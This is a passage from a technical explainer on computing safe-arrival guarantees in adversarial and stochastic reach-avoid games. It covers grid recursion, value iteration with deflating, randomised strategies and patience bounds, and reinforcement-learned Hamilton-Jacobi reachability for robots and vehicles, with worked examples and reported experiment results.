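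The target is a relative position within 0.2 m and a relative velocity within 0.2 m/s. The quadrotor fails if it drifts more than 1.2 m away or its relative velocity exceeds 1 m/s. With a grid of 61 by 41 nodes and a horizon of ten steps, the recursion gives a max-min value for every starting position and velocity. The value is 1 over the target and falls towards the edges of the safe region. From any start inside the 0.8 contour, the max-min policy succeeds with probability at least 0.8, even if the vehicle reacts to each roll command within the same tenth of a second, which a real driver could not do.

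An earlier treatment of the same task used hard bounds on the disturbances. Kamgarpour and colleagues argue that the probabilistic version is useful when engineers have no such bounds but can fit a noise distribution to flight data. But normally distributed noise has no maximum size, so every start outside the target carries some risk of failure.

One weakness of the 0.8 figure is that it comes from a grid whose nodes are about 4 cm and 5 cm/s apart, roughly the size of the noise in a single step. By 2013, researchers had proved that the error of this kind of grid shrinks in proportion to the spacing for one-player safety problems, but Ding and colleagues still listed a convergence proof for the two-player case as future work that year.

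Second, the calculation covers one axis at a time. To hover over the vehicle, the quadrotor must be within tolerance on both axes at once, but it can settle along one axis and drift out again before it settles along the other. So a value of 0.8 on each axis does not guarantee a 0.8 probability of success on both, or even 0.64, the product of the two.

### Games with no deadline

With a deadline, the recursion stops after $N$ applications and the answer is exact, apart from any error due to the grid. Without a deadline, the recursion may continue forever, and Ding and colleagues left this case open for continuous states. Computer scientists have a good solution for turn-based games with finitely many states. The game with a guard who sees the robot's choice fits this format if each choice by the robot leads to an intermediate state where the guard moves.

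Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from $V_0$, produces values that never decrease and that converge to the max-min value with no deadline. However, a small change from one application to the next doesn't guarantee that the values are close to this limit. Suppose a robot reaches its goal with probability one in a million at each step and otherwise stays where it is, in no danger. With unlimited time it succeeds with probability 1, but after one application the computed value has risen only from 0 to 0.000001. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.00001 would stop there, with an error of almost 1.

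Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues point out in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2018) that the tools of the time used this kind of stopping rule and could therefore return arbitrarily wrong answers. The only known way to get a guarantee from the standard iteration was to run it for a number of steps exponential in the size of the game, which was infeasible even for small games.

One remedy is to run a second iteration from above, starting with the value 1 everywhere except in states from which the agent has already lost. The true value always lies between the values from the two iterations, so the gap between them bounds the error. However, the upper values can get stuck above the true value. Suppose a robot can walk back and forth between two rooms, and the only way out leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and to a crash otherwise. The true value of both rooms is 0.5. But both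 upper values start at 1 and never fall, because the robot can always move to the other room, whose upper value is also 1, even though a robot that walks back and forth forever never reaches the goal.

Such a set of states is called an end component. The players can keep the game inside it forever by choosing suitable actions. Without an opponent, merging its states into one solves the problem, because the agent can reach the best exit from any of them, so they all have the same value. With an opponent, the states may have different values. Suppose a guard controls a hall between two rooms. Room A has an exit that leads to the goal with probability 0.3, and room B has one that leads there with probability 0.6. From either room, the robot can take the exit or step back into the hall, where the guard decides which room it enters next. The guard will always send it to room A, so the hall and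 room A are worth 0.3, while room B is worth 0.6. Merging all three would wrongly give the hall and room A a value of 0.6. The correct merger depends on which exit is better, and an algorithm that has only approximate values for the exits may never be able to determine this if they are equally good.

Kelmendi and colleagues leave the states separate and reduce the upper values, a step they call deflating. After each ordinary update, their algorithm uses the lower values to identify opponent moves that currently look like mistakes, such as sending the robot to room B. It ignores those moves and looks for the end components that remain, here the one formed by the hall and room A. It then reduces the upper value of every state in the component to that of the agent's best exit, which is 0.3.

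This reduction is valid even if the algorithm has misjudged the opponent's moves. The opponent can always keep to moves that stay inside the component, and the agent must leave it to reach the target, so no state inside can have a higher value than the agent's best exit. Kelmendi and colleagues proved that, with this step, the lower and upper values both converge to the true value. A user can choose a precision in advance, or stop the program at any time and get a valid error bound.

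The extra work was modest in tests. On a game with 62,245 states, the two-sided method and the standard method in PRISM-games, a program that verifies properties of stochastic games, each took 8 seconds. On another game, with thousands of components that need deflating, the two-sided method took 7 seconds and the standard method took 3. Deflating used over 80% of the two-sided method's running time. A third method simulated runs from the starting state and updated only the states it visited. On the first game, it visited 767 states and still gave a guaranteed error bound. It was slower, at 17 seconds, because the whole game was small enough for the other methods to build quickly.

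### Why grids run out

Model checkers need a finite game, and placing a grid over the continuous states can produce one. For systems with noise but no adversary, Abate, Katoen and colleagues describe approximating the continuous system by a finite Markov chain and then checking the property on the chain. This approach is limited by the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of continuous dimensions. The computation needed for each further gain in accuracy grows exponentially too. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of nodes by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

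The quadrotor calculation had 2,501 nodes and 81 pairs of actions, so each step required computing about 200,000 expected values. Treating both horizontal axes together would have avoided the doubtful separation between them, but it would have required about 6.3 million nodes and 6,561 pairs of actions, or 41 billion expected values per step.

In the aircraft study by Ding and colleagues, the state has three dimensions (the second aircraft's relative position in the plane and its relative heading), and the grid has 121 × 81 × 73 nodes, or about 715,000. A computer can calculate the policy before the flight and store it as a lookup table. A third aircraft would add three dimensions and bring the grid to about 500 billion nodes at the same resolution. Ding and colleagues suggest treating several aircraft in pairs, with controllers deciding which pairs to deal with first. This is practical but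 gives no guarantee for the whole group, because turning away from one aircraft may mean turning towards another.

A 2013 estimate put the practical limit for grids at about four continuous dimensions. Faster machines and better tools have raised that limit since, but each added dimension still multiplies the number of grid points. The game with 62,245 states is about as large as a three-dimensional grid with 40 points along each axis. Those tests are from 2018 and used small models, so they do not show how large a game today's tools can solve. Even a tool that could handle a thousand times as many states would gain fewer than two dimensions at the same resolution. A full model of a quadrotor's motion has twelve dimensions even without an opponent, and a grid with ten points per axis would have a trillion points.

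The recursion assumes that both players observe the state exactly. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) concerns controllers with imperfect sensors, which have to plan over their beliefs about the state. These beliefs generally have far more dimensions than the state itself, which makes the probability even harder to compute.

Ding and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce the computation: using a fine grid only where it is needed, and representing the value by a formula with adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning often uses such a formula and fits its parameters to sampled runs, so it needs neither a table of every state nor an explicit model. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* applies learning to the one-player problem with noise. However, when a fitted formula replaces the exact recursion,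 the theorem no longer guarantees that the computed value is a lower bound on the agent's probability of success.

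## Does it matter who moves first, and must the agent randomise?

In the two-building calculation, the guard saw the robot's choice before moving. In the original corridor game, either player would gain 15 percentage points by seeing the other's choice.

| Order of play | Robot's best policy | Guard's best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard sees the robot's choice | Go right | Follow the robot | 0.40 |
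| Neither sees the other's choice | Go left 30% of the time | Go left 50% of the time | 0.55 |
| The robot sees the guard's choice | Avoid the guard | Go left | 0.70 |

As in the second building, a guard who sees the robot's choice limits the robot's probability of success to 0.40. A robot that sees the guard's choice takes the other corridor. It then succeeds with probability 0.7 if the guard is on the left and 0.9 if the guard is on the right, so the guard goes left.

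Suppose both choose at once, and the robot goes left with probability $p$. If the guard goes left, the robot succeeds with probability $0.2p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.5p$. If the guard goes right, the robot succeeds with probability $0.9p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.5p$. As $p$ rises, the first probability falls and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal, at $p = 0.3$, where both are 0.55. The guard can hold the robot to 0.55 by choosing left or right with equal probability.

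Randomising helps only if the guard can't see the result of the draw. A guard who knows that the robot goes left 30% of the time still can't push its probability of success below 0.55. But if the robot turns its wheels before it sets off and the guard notices, the same policy succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.34. Always going right guarantees 0.40 either way, so it is the cautious choice for designers who don't know whether the guard can see the result.

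### When players take turns

The order in which players move is different from the order in which they announce their policies. Game theorists call a game determined if it makes no difference which player has to announce a complete policy first:

$$\sup_{\pi}\inf_{\sigma} r^{\pi,\sigma}(x) = \inf_{\sigma}\sup_{\pi} r^{\pi,\sigma}(x).$$

Here "sup" and "inf" mean the highest and lowest values that the players can achieve or approach. When the guard sees the robot's choice, the value is 0.40 whether the robot first announces "I will go right" or the guard first announces "I will follow the robot". When both choose at once and neither may randomise, the value is 0.40 if the robot announces first and 0.70 if the guard does. If both may randomise, the value is 0.55 whichever player announces its probabilities first. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that, with randomising, the order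 makes no difference to the value of any finite table of this kind.

The agent does not need to randomise in turn-based games with finitely many states. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) states the standard results for reaching a target with no deadline. These games are determined, meaning that their value is the same whichever player commits to a policy first, and deterministic policies that depend only on the current state do as well as any others. The same holds for reach-avoid problems if we make every unsafe state a dead end.

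A deterministic policy suffices because no other player chooses an action at the same time as the agent. If the agent randomises between two actions, its probability of success is a weighted average of the two actions' success probabilities, which cannot exceed the higher one. The policy can ignore the history because the current state determines what can happen next. However, the agent must choose carefully between equally good actions. In the earlier example of two connected rooms, moving to the other room has the same value as taking the exit, but a robot that always moves to the other room never leaves.

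With a deadline, the best action can also depend on the number of steps left, since a robot short of time may have to take a faster, riskier route. The restriction to finitely many states matters too, because turn-based games with infinitely many states may have no optimal policy, or only ones that need unlimited memory (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021, *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*).

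### Reacting in continuous time

In continuous time there are no turns, so control theorists specify what each player can react to. A non-anticipative strategy is a rule that maps the other player's actions over time to a reply. If the other player's actions are the same up to time $t$ in two scenarios, the replies must also be the same up to time $t$. A player with such a strategy can react to the other's current action but not to future ones.

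Worst-case analyses often give the opponent this advantage of reacting instantly, which is the continuous version of a guard seeing the robot's choice. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds against slower ones with the same range of actions.

For many vehicles, this pessimistic assumption makes no difference. If the equations of motion add the two players' effects, each player's best action at any instant is the same whatever the other does, so seeing the other's action gives no advantage. In discrete time, the order can matter even when the effects add. In the example that Ding and colleagues worked out by hand, an agent starting at 0.3 succeeds with probability 1/8 if the opponent sees its action first, and with probability 1/4 if the agent sees the opponent's push first and can cancel it.

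Randomising can also help in continuous time when the order of moves matters. *Mixed Strategies for Deterministic Differential Games*, by Fleming and Hernández-Hernández, defines a continuous-time game with randomised strategies whose value is the limit of the values of discrete-time games.

### Predictable paths

*Safe Navigation in Adversarial Environments* (Keidar and Agmon) studies an agent that has to reach a safehouse on a map without meeting a pursuer. Both move at the same time, and each can reproduce the other's calculations. If the agent always takes the shortest path, a pursuer who learns its position can work out the rest of the route and wait for it along the way.

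Suppose there are three separate routes of equal length and the pursuer can block one. An agent that always takes the same route never gets through once the pursuer knows which route it is, while an agent that picks a route at random gets through two times in three. But if the pursuer sees which route the agent has started on and can still get ahead of it, the random choice no longer helps, unless there are junctions further along where the agent can choose at random again.

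Keidar and Agmon's agent chooses at random at each junction, and it changes the probabilities when it learns where the pursuer is. They considered it infeasible to compute an exact equilibrium, partly because the game has no fixed length, so they based the probabilities on a safety score for each point on the map. They report that updating the plan along the way significantly raises the agent's chance of arriving.

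Sometimes the agent must randomise to be sure of reaching its goal. In an example from *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007), one player throws snowballs at one of two windows, and the other stands behind one of them. For any deterministic sequence of throws, the second player can dodge forever. If the thrower chooses the window by tossing a coin each time, every throw hits with probability 1/2, so the thrower eventually hits with probability 1.

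### The hide-or-run game

In that game, the thrower has an optimal policy. When both players move at once, the player trying to reach a target may not have one, as in a related game. A runner hiding behind a bush wants to get home, and a thrower has a single snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs, and the thrower throws or waits. If the runner runs while the thrower throws, the runner fails. If the runner runs while the thrower waits, or hides while the thrower throws, the runner gets home. If the runner hides and the thrower waits, they play another round.

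Let $V_N$ be the runner's max-min value with $N$ rounds to play, with $V_0 = 0$. The runner's probability of success in each case is:

| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner runs** | 0 | 1 |
| **Runner hides** | 1 | $V_{N-1}$ |

If the runner runs with probability $p$, the probability of success is $1-p$ against a throw and $p + (1-p)V_{N-1}$ against a wait. Setting these equal gives

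$$p = \frac{1-V_{N-1}}{2-V_{N-1}}, \qquad V_N = 1-p = \frac{1}{2-V_{N-1}}.$$

The values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so $V_N = N/(N+1)$. With $N$ rounds left, the runner should run with probability $1/(N+1)$.

This is because, over the whole game, the policy is equivalent to picking one of $N+1$ plans with equal probability: run in round 1, run in round 2, and so on up to round $N$, or never run. A thrower who throws in round 5 wins only if the runner has picked round 5, and one who never throws wins only if the runner never runs, so the runner fails with probability $1/(N+1)$ in either case. The thrower can also choose with equal probability between throwing in each of the $N$ rounds and never throwing, which limits the runner's probability of success to $N/(N+1)$.

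With no limit on the number of rounds, the value is 1. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the runner runs with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ in every round, the thrower does best by throwing at once, and the runner still succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The runner can make this probability as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$.

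But no policy guarantees success with probability exactly 1. If the runner never runs, the thrower can wait forever and the runner never gets home. If the runner runs with positive probability in some round, the thrower can wait for the first such round and throw then, hitting the runner with positive probability. The guarantee approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but is 0 at $\varepsilon = 0$.

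De Alfaro and colleagues named the game and adapted it from Kumar and Shiau's 1981 paper, *Existence of Value and Randomized Strategies in Zero-Sum Discrete-Time Stochastic Dynamic Games*. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, trace it further back, to a 1957 paper by Hugh Everett. Everett proved that these simultaneous-move games are determined and that the player trying to reach the target always has a policy whose guarantee is within any chosen margin of the value. That policy randomises but depends only on the current state. The player trying to prevent arrival always has an exactly optimal policy.

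The jump at $\varepsilon = 0$ is a practical problem for learned policies. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) used the game as a benchmark, and their algorithm learned to hide with probability 0.999, which guarantees a success probability of 0.999 with unlimited time. However, developers often make a trained agent always take its most probable action when they deploy it. This agent would then always hide, and its guaranteed success probability would be zero.

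A deadline also changes which policy is best. If the thrower keeps waiting, a runner who runs with probability 0.001 each round gets home within 100 rounds only 9.5% of the time. The best policy for 100 rounds guarantees a 99% chance of getting home.

### Patience

Everett also introduced the patience of a policy, which is $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest positive probability the policy gives to any action. A deterministic policy has a patience of 1. In hide-or-run with no deadline, a runner that uses the same probabilities in every round needs a patience of at least 100 to guarantee a 99% chance of success.

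Linking several such games makes the required patience grow extremely fast. In Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen's version, Dante climbs the seven terraces of Purgatory by guessing each day whether Lucifer has hidden a penny heads up or tails up. A correct guess takes him up one terrace. A wrong guess of "heads" sends him back to the bottom, and a wrong guess of "tails" ends the game in failure. With unlimited time, the value is 1. But any policy that guarantees Dante a 75% chance of reaching Paradise allows Lucifer to keep him in Purgatory for about $10^{25}$ years. If such a policy depends only on the current terrace, it must use a probability smaller than 1 in $10^{34}$.

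*The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2018) extended this to games with $N$ undecided positions and $m$ actions per player. In its generalised Purgatory, when $N$ is large, even a policy that guarantees only $4m^{-N/2}$ needs a patience of at least $2^{m^{N/3}}$, although the true value is 1. The paper also cites an upper bound, which is that every such game has a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the value with patience at most $(1/\varepsilon)^{m^{O(N)}}$, where $O(N)$ means at most a constant times $N$. Both bounds are doubly exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with $N$.

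Value iteration, which applies the basic recursion repeatedly, is correspondingly slow. For generalised Purgatory with even $N$, the computed value is still at most $3m^{-N/2}$ after fewer than $2^{m^{N/2}}$ applications. With ten positions and two actions, the computed value is still below 0.1 after four billion applications. With twenty positions, it is still below 0.003 after $10^{308}$ applications.

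These low figures are the correct values of the game with a deadline, but they underestimate its value with unlimited time.

Strategy iteration, another standard method, repeatedly computes the opponent's best response to the current policy and then improves the policy. In the game with Dante's seven terraces, its policy guaranteed only 0.248 after 100 million rounds. At that point, the computer's arithmetic was no longer precise enough to represent the policy. Hansen and colleagues estimate that a policy guaranteeing more than 0.9 would need about 64 decimal digits.

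The same bounds limit learned policies. Suppose a learning method gives every action a probability of at least 1% so that the agent keeps exploring. Its policy then has a patience of at most 100. By the Purgatory theorem, if such a policy depends only on the current terrace, the chance of success it guarantees Dante is below 25%, however long the agent trains.

Discounting avoids extreme patience in hide-or-run, but it changes the objective. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, the runner has an optimal policy of running with probability 0.091 in each round. Without discounting, that policy guarantees about 0.909, even though the value is 1.

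The opponent may also need extreme patience. In *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015) modified Purgatory so that a coin toss before each attempt decides which player has to climb. Both players then need doubly exponential patience to play close to optimally. Even a game with one undecided state can require patience that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

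These games are deliberately extreme, and most robot tasks have a deadline that rules out waiting $10^{25}$ years. But the games show that a simultaneous-move game can be hard to solve even when it has few states.

### Several opponents

The simplest way to handle several opponents is to treat them as one player who chooses all their actions together. This is safe because such a player can do anything the separate opponents can. But it may be too pessimistic, since real opponents may see different things, have different aims or get in each other's way.

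Suppose a robot and two guards each choose one of two corridors at the same time, and the robot fails only if both guards choose its corridor. A robot that picks each corridor with equal probability guarantees at least a 50% chance of success. It can't guarantee more, because it must take one of the corridors with a probability of at least 50%, and both guards may go there.

The guards can hold the robot to a success probability of 0.5 without knowing its policy if they toss one coin and go to the same corridor. If they have to toss separate coins, the best they can do is each go left half the time. Both are then in the robot's corridor only a quarter of the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.75. The game is therefore not determined when the guards have to randomise separately, because the robot gets 0.5 if it announces its policy first and 0.75 if the guards announce theirs first.

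The robot's own guarantee is 50% in both cases. Hansen and colleagues note in the Purgatory paper that, against a fixed policy, some deterministic reply always does at least as much damage as any other. Guards who know the robot's policy can agree on such a reply in advance and carry it out without a shared coin, as long as each can see the full state. If each guard sees only part of the building, they may be unable to carry it out, and the single-player model then understates the robot's guarantee.

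The single-player model also becomes slow to compute. Three vehicles with nine possible accelerations each have 729 joint actions, and the recursion must evaluate all of them in every state.

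## How can an agent learn from which states it can always reach the goal safely?

Grids become too large after a few dimensions, so most robot problems need another way to work out what the agent can guarantee. One simplification is to leave out the noise, so that the next state $x' = f(x,a,d)$ depends only on the current state $x$, the agent's action $a$ and the opponent's reply $d$. Control theorists call $d$ a disturbance and assume only that it stays within known bounds. It can stand for a hostile driver, a gust of wind or, as *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) notes, friction that the designers left out of the model.

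If there is no noise and the opponent sees each action before replying, every state has a max-min value of either 1, meaning the agent can force a safe arrival, or 0, meaning the opponent can prevent one. The states with value 1 form the reach-avoid set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds this set by computing a value function whose sign at each state shows whether that state belongs to the set. The method is named after the partial differential equation that this function satisfies in continuous time.

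In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to approximate this function for systems too large for a grid. Li, Lee and colleagues did the same in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

### Two margin functions

A value of 0 or 1 gives a learning program no information about how close a state is to the edge of the set. Hamilton–Jacobi methods therefore use margin functions, whose sign shows whether a state is in a set and whose size indicates how far the state is from the edge.

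Li and colleagues use two of them. The first, $r(x)$, is positive in the target set and nowhere else. The second, $c(x)$, is positive where the state is safe. For a warehouse vehicle, $r$ could be its distance inside the edge of the loading dock, counted as negative outside, and $c$ could be its spare clearance from the nearest obstacle. A run has arrived safely at step $t$ exactly when

$$\min\Big\{\,r(x_t),\; \min_{\tau \le t} c(x_\tau)\Big\} > 0,$$

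because the smallest of several numbers is positive only if they all are. The agent tries to make this quantity large at some step, and the opponent tries to keep it small at every step. In a sum of rewards, a good stretch can make up for a collision. In a minimum, it can't.

### The operator on four states

To find the value function, Li and colleagues repeatedly apply the operator

$$B[V](x) = \min\Big\{c(x),\; \max\big\{r(x),\; \gamma \max_a \min_d V(f(x,a,d))\big\}\Big\},$$

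where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The innermost part finds the action with the best worst-case successor. The operator discounts that successor's value, replaces it with $r(x)$ if that is higher, and finally caps the result at the current clearance $c(x)$.

Suppose the vehicle can be in one of four places. At the dock, it can stay where it is. From the aisle, it can always drive into the dock. From the yard, it can enter the aisle or take a shortcut to the dock, where a forklift driver can hit it. From the bay, the forklift driver decides whether to let it into the aisle or keep it waiting. A crash is permanent and has margins of −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a starting value of 0 everywhere, the operator gives:

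| | Dock | Aisle | Yard | Bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin $r$ | 1 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
| Safety margin $c$ | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Value after one application | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After three | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |

The narrow clearance limits the aisle's value to min{0.5, 0.9 × 1} = 0.5. In the yard, the shortcut is worth −1 because the driver would choose the crash. The vehicle therefore enters the aisle, which gives the yard a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Further applications change none of these values, and the reach-avoid set consists of the dock, the aisle and the yard.

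The bay's value is 0 because the driver can keep the vehicle waiting forever but can't make it crash. A negative value would mean that the driver could force a crash before the vehicle arrived.

### Why the answer doesn't depend on the discount factor

Suppose two candidate value functions differ by at most 1 in any state. Their best worst-case successor values then also differ by at most 1, and discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$ reduces this to at most 0.9. Comparing both results with the same $r(x)$ and $c(x)$ can't widen the gap. Each application of $B$ therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most $\gamma$, which makes $B$ a contraction. This means $V = B[V]$ has exactly one solution, and applying $B$ repeatedly converges to it from any starting values.

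Without discounting, the equation may have more than one solution. For the bay, it would require only that the value equal the smaller of itself and the aisle's value, so any number from −3 to 0.5 would satisfy it. A positive number would wrongly put the bay in the reach-avoid set. The same problem arose earlier with the two connected rooms, whose upper values supported each other.

Discounting solves this problem without changing the set. It multiplies the margins at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and a positive number stays positive when multiplied by a positive factor. Li and colleagues therefore proved that the states with positive value are exactly the reach-avoid set, whatever the discount factor. (Their theorem allows $\gamma = 0$, but at that setting only states already in the target have positive values.)

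The earlier operator of Hsu and colleagues discounts differently. They interpret $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run ends at the current step, and average over the two possibilities. With their signs reversed to match and an opponent added, the operator is

$$(1-\gamma)\min\{r(x),c(x)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{c(x),\max\big\{r(x),\max_a\min_d V(f(x,a,d))\big\}\Big\}.$$

This is also a contraction, but its first term is negative everywhere outside the target, which lowers the values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the aisle's value is 0.25 and the yard's is −0.275, so the yard drops out of the set even though the vehicle can reach the dock from there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the yard's value is 0.42, so the yard is back in the set. For problems without an opponent, Hsu and colleagues proved that the computed set always lies inside the true set and, under mild conditions, approaches it as $\gamma$ approaches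 1. They therefore raise $\gamma$ gradually during training.

Li and colleagues' operator needs no such schedule in theory, but $\gamma$ still matters in practice. If the dock is 30 steps away and $\gamma = 0.5$, a margin of 1 shrinks to about one billionth, too small for a neural network to distinguish from 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it shrinks only to 0.21.

A discount factor very close to 1 causes a different problem because the value can then jump between nearby states, and neural networks fit such jumps poorly. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows such a jump in a one-dimensional system. The state follows $x' = 1.01x + 0.01(a+d)$, where the agent can push with strength up to 1 and the opponent with strength up to 0.5. The target is below −1 and the unsafe set begins at −2. The agent can win from any safe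 state below 0.5, but from 0.5 upwards the drift and the opponent together are too strong. The undiscounted value therefore falls from about 0.5 to −1.5 at x = 0.5. With a discount factor below about 0.99, the value has no jump.

### A penalty for optimism

A learned value that is too low makes the agent overcautious, but one that is too high can put a dangerous state in the set. Li and colleagues therefore adapted conservative Q-learning, a method that penalises high values during training. In its exact form, the method subtracts a constant $\lambda$ each time it applies the operator. They proved that the resulting value $V_\lambda$ satisfies

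$$V(x) - \frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V_\lambda(x) \;\le\; V(x) - \lambda.$$

In the warehouse, with $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the dock's value falls from 1 to 0.95, the smallest drop the bounds allow. The bay's value falls from 0 to −0.5, the largest drop, because the penalty applies at every step of waiting and adds up to $0.05 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + \cdots = 0.5$. This excludes the bay by making its borderline value clearly negative. The yard keeps a positive value of 0.355, but with $\lambda = 0.3$ it would be excluded too.

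The upper bound makes the method safe, since any state with a positive penalised value also has a positive true value. The lower bound only loosely limits how cautious the method can become. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, it allows penalised values up to 5 below the true ones. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, no true value exceeds 2, so the bound doesn't rule out the possibility that no state has a positive penalised value.

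### What a neural network does to the guarantee

All these theorems concern the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates. Training reduces the average squared difference between the two sides of $V = B[V]$ over sampled states. Even if this average is small, the network's value can still have the wrong sign in some states. In the bay, where the true value is 0, any upward error makes the sign wrong. Training can also settle on a poor solution, since it isn't guaranteed to find the best network.

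A general bound on such errors, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, quote for one-player problems, gives little comfort. Suppose each update of the value is wrong by at most $\delta$ in every state, and each choice of action costs at most $\varepsilon$. The resulting policy's value is eventually within

$$\frac{\varepsilon + 2\beta\delta}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

of the best, where $\beta$ is the factor by which the operator shrinks differences. With $\beta = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.001$ and perfect choices of action, this comes to 19.8. The bound is pessimistic, but it shows why a tiny training error proves little when all the margins are below 2.

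Li and colleagues tested their method on three simulated carts, whose positions and velocities make up a six-dimensional state. The agent accelerates one cart along a vertical track and has to bring it within 2 units of the centre while staying at least 2 units from the other two carts, which are on horizontal tracks. The opponent pushes the agent's cart, not the other two, half as hard as the agent can. For each of three penalties, Li and colleagues trained a network, drew 1,000 starting states from the set the network had learned, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, or 20 simulated seconds.

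| Penalty $\lambda$ | Starts that ended in safe arrival | Size of learned set, relative to no penalty | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 100% | 1,290 |
| 0.01 | 88.4% | 99.7% | 1,650 |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 82.5% | 1,470 |

The success rate rose with the penalty, as the theory suggests, but the penalty may not be the only cause. Dropping 0.3% of the states from a set can remove only about 0.3 percentage points of failures, yet the success rate rose by 3 points between the first two rows. The rest of the increase must come from a better policy, a set that gained some states while losing others, or chance. The networks also trained for different lengths of time. The largest penalty has a clear drawback, since it removes more than a sixth of the set.

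In theory, success is guaranteed from every state in the true set, so even a 91.3% success rate falls well short. Some failures may be runs that would have reached the goal after the cut-off, since the theory has no time limit. The others show that the learned set wrongly includes some states, or that the learned policy fails from states where it could have succeeded.

The successes are weaker evidence than they look, because the opponent in these runs came from the same network as the agent. The network's errors can affect both players, and Li and colleagues found a few states where the two policies were incompatible. A best response to the agent's policy would cause at least as many failures. The percentages, such as 85.4%, are shares of starting states rather than reach-avoid probabilities, because with no noise and two fixed policies, each start either always succeeds or always fails.

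Hsu and colleagues measured how often a learned opponent fails to find moves that would stop the attacker. In their game, an attacking car tries to reach a target while a defending car tries to catch it. The network's predictions had a false-success rate of 23.3% even against the learned defender. They then sampled starts from which the attacker had won and searched $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences of defender moves for one that would stop it. They found one for 33% of these starts. The search changed the defender's action only once every five steps, so a finer search might have found more.

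### Later work

The 2022 operator is still in use. In 2024, Li and colleagues added a check after training. It simulates the learned policy without disturbances, calculates how far the permitted disturbances could push the system from the simulated path, and accepts a starting state only if the margins stay positive across that whole range of deviations. Errors in the learned value function can't make the check accept an unsafe starting state, but it may still do so if the model or the disturbance bound is wrong.

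They tried this on simulated highway overtaking, with ten state dimensions, and on drone racing, with twelve. Under random disturbances, the policy succeeded from 99.24% of starts in the learned highway set and 88.89% in the learned drone set. From starts that passed the less conservative of two versions of the check, it succeeded every time in both tasks. With real drones, it overtook a rival from all 50 certified starts tested, excluding a few crashes that they blamed on low batteries and tracking failures. The rival was a mild opponent, since it flew straight for the gate and its acceleration could differ from the predicted value by only 0.1 m/s².

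An agent may reach a target but be unable to stay there. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024) used the operator twice, first to find the part of the target where the agent can stay, and then to reach that part. In a simulated air taxi with 18 state dimensions, their policy arrived safely and stayed in 93.0% of 1,000 runs against learned disturbances. An ordinary reach-avoid policy reached the target safely in 98.9% of runs but never stayed, because it arrived too fast to stop.

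Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, learned a safe set for cars from more than 300 emergency manoeuvres by professional drivers. Their margin combines distance from the obstacle with the car's stability, and they used the resulting value as a safety cost while training a steering policy. Their equation includes the most damaging disturbance, but their training target uses the recorded next state. The learned set therefore reflects the disturbances that occurred on the test track rather than the worst case, and the obstacle never moved.

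In simulation, all three methods avoided collision in every run over ten random seeds. Their full method also returned to its lane and reached the goal every time, compared with 70% of runs for a version whose safety cost considered only the current margin. A version with the learned set but a simpler way of adjusting the penalty reached the goal in 90% of runs. On a real slippery surface at about 15 m/s, their policy's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, roughly half the 1.24 m/s of a conventional planner, in the single comparison they describe in detail.

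Lee and colleagues removed the discount factor. They divide the time before a deadline into slices and work backwards. In each slice, the new value is a weighted average of the value in the next slice, which is already known, and the value at a nearby state in the same slice, capped by the safety margin. Because the known part has a fixed weight, each update shrinks errors in the unknown part, which makes the update a contraction. They proved that the exact solution converges to the undiscounted value as the steps in time and space shrink. They tested the method on systems with up to 40 dimensions, but their model has no opponent and covers only whether the system can avoid failure.

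### Why a margin is not a probability

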